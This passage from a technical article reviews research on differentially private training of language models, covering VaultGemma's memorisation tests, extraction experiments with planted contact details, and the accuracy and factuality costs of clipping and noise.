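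Che and colleagues also show that the memorisation score can fail completely to reflect the risk of extraction. They construct one model that has memorised its data but from which nobody can extract it, and another that reproduces its data in full although loss-based scores indicate no memorisation.

### VaultGemma

*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model that Google researchers trained entirely in this way. The model has 1 billion parameters and a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). The memorisation score of a single sequence is therefore at most 0.76.

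The noise multiplier was 0.614 and the average batch contained about 518,000 sequences, which gives a noise scale of 0.0000012C per parameter. Across a billion parameters, the noise vector has a length of about 0.04C, compared with at most C for the average clipped gradient. With a batch of 512 sequences, its length would be about 38C, far larger than the gradient. Large batches are the main reason private training at this scale is possible, because averaging over more sequences shrinks the noise without changing the limit on each example's gradient.

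To test for memorisation, the researchers took about a million passages from the training data, gave VaultGemma 50 tokens of each and compared its continuation with the next 50. They counted a match if at most 10% of the continuation differed. They found no memorised passages, whereas every earlier Gemma model without private training had memorised some. VaultGemma had plenty of opportunity to memorise, since its 100,000 training steps covered about 53 trillion tokens, roughly four times the size of its dataset.

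However, the guarantee is weaker for repeated documents, because it counts each copy separately and the training mixture could include the same document up to seven times. For seven copies of a sequence, simply multiplying ε by seven gives 14, which makes the limit on the score practically 1.

The model was also much less accurate than Gemma 3 1B, a similar-sized model without private training:

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) |
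|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (easy science questions) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sentence's ending) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| Social IQA (social situations) | 46.2% | 49.3% | not reported |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

Sinha and colleagues report that VaultGemma performs about as well as non-private models from five years earlier. Privacy doesn't account for the whole gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, because Gemma 3 also has a newer training recipe. The gap is largest on TriviaQA, where answers depend on specific facts that may appear only rarely in the training data.

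### Clipping and noise tested separately

In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) separated the effect of noise from that of clipping by comparing ordinary training, clipping alone, and clipping with noise at ε = 5. They fine-tuned four models on about 83,000 examples containing 800 planted email addresses and phone numbers, each appearing between 1 and 50 times. An extraction succeeded if the model produced the address or number when given the text before it.

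| Model | Copies of each value | Extracted, ordinary training | Extracted, clipping | Extracted, clipping and noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 | 88.1% | 40.8% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 20 | 94.7% | 38.7% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 50 | 61.7% | 83.3% | 0% |
| VaultGemma | 50 | 45.8% | about 45% | 0% |

Clipping alone mostly delayed memorisation. When the training data contained 50 copies of each planted value, Llama reproduced every value despite clipping, and Gemma 3 leaked more with clipping than without. When noise was added to clipping, none of 9,600 attempts extracted a planted value, and neither did sampling ten answers for each value. VaultGemma's private pretraining didn't protect the data used in an ordinary fine-tuning run.

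At ε = 5, the privacy theorem guarantees practically nothing for a value that appears 50 times, because the privacy budget for all 50 occurrences together can be as high as 250. The theorem therefore doesn't explain the absence of leaks, which suggests that in practice noise protects repeated text much better than the worst-case bound guarantees.

The loss of accuracy was large. These are the results on MNLI, a test with three possible answers about whether one sentence follows from another:

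| Model | Ordinary training | Clipping | Clipping and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 86.5% | 86.3% | 73.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 78.8% | 80.7% | 47.4% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 74.6% | 78.3% | 58.0% |
| VaultGemma | 54.1% | 63.9% | 32.4% |

Clipping preserved or improved accuracy, while adding noise lowered it for every model. VaultGemma with noise did no better than guessing. Some of the protection may therefore come from the models learning less overall. All the runs used AdamW at the same learning rate, and strong noise makes its effective steps smaller. A comparison at equal accuracy would show how selectively noise suppresses memorisation. Noor and colleagues also didn't test noise without clipping, so we can't tell from this experiment how much clipping contributes once noise is present.

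*Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) compares several ways to stop fine-tuned Llama models from repeating personal data. Private training reduced leaks the most in the 1-billion-parameter model, with little loss of performance. But even the most effective methods removed only about 40% of direct leaks.

### The loss of rare facts

If noise limits useful memorisation as well as harmful memorisation, privately trained models should retain fewer facts. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues tested this with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026). They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles written after its original training data ended, prompted it to write articles on the same subjects, and measured the share of its claims that the real articles supported.

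| Training | Articles on AI | Articles on science |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Private, ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Private, ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

Private fine-tuning lost most of the improvement. On the AI articles, whose subjects mostly didn't exist when GPT-J was first trained, the model at ε = 8 was no more accurate than before fine-tuning. The drop at ε = 16 on those articles wasn't statistically significant, but human raters found more unsupported claims in the private model's text.

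The private models made false claims about what they had failed to learn, rather than only leaving it out. Ramesh and colleagues found that private training spreads the model's predictions over more possible next words, which makes wrong ones more likely. VaultGemma also made more false claims than the ordinary Gemma models.

A further experiment varied how often each fact appeared in the training data. A privately trained model learned a fact only if it appeared several times, and under stricter privacy budgets the model didn't learn facts even at the highest frequencies tested. At ε = 8 the theoretical limit on the memorisation score is 0.999, so the privacy guarantee would let a model memorise a fact from a single example. The noise and clipping needed for that guarantee prevented far more memorisation than the guarantee required, and they also stopped the model from learning correct facts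 that appeared only a few times.
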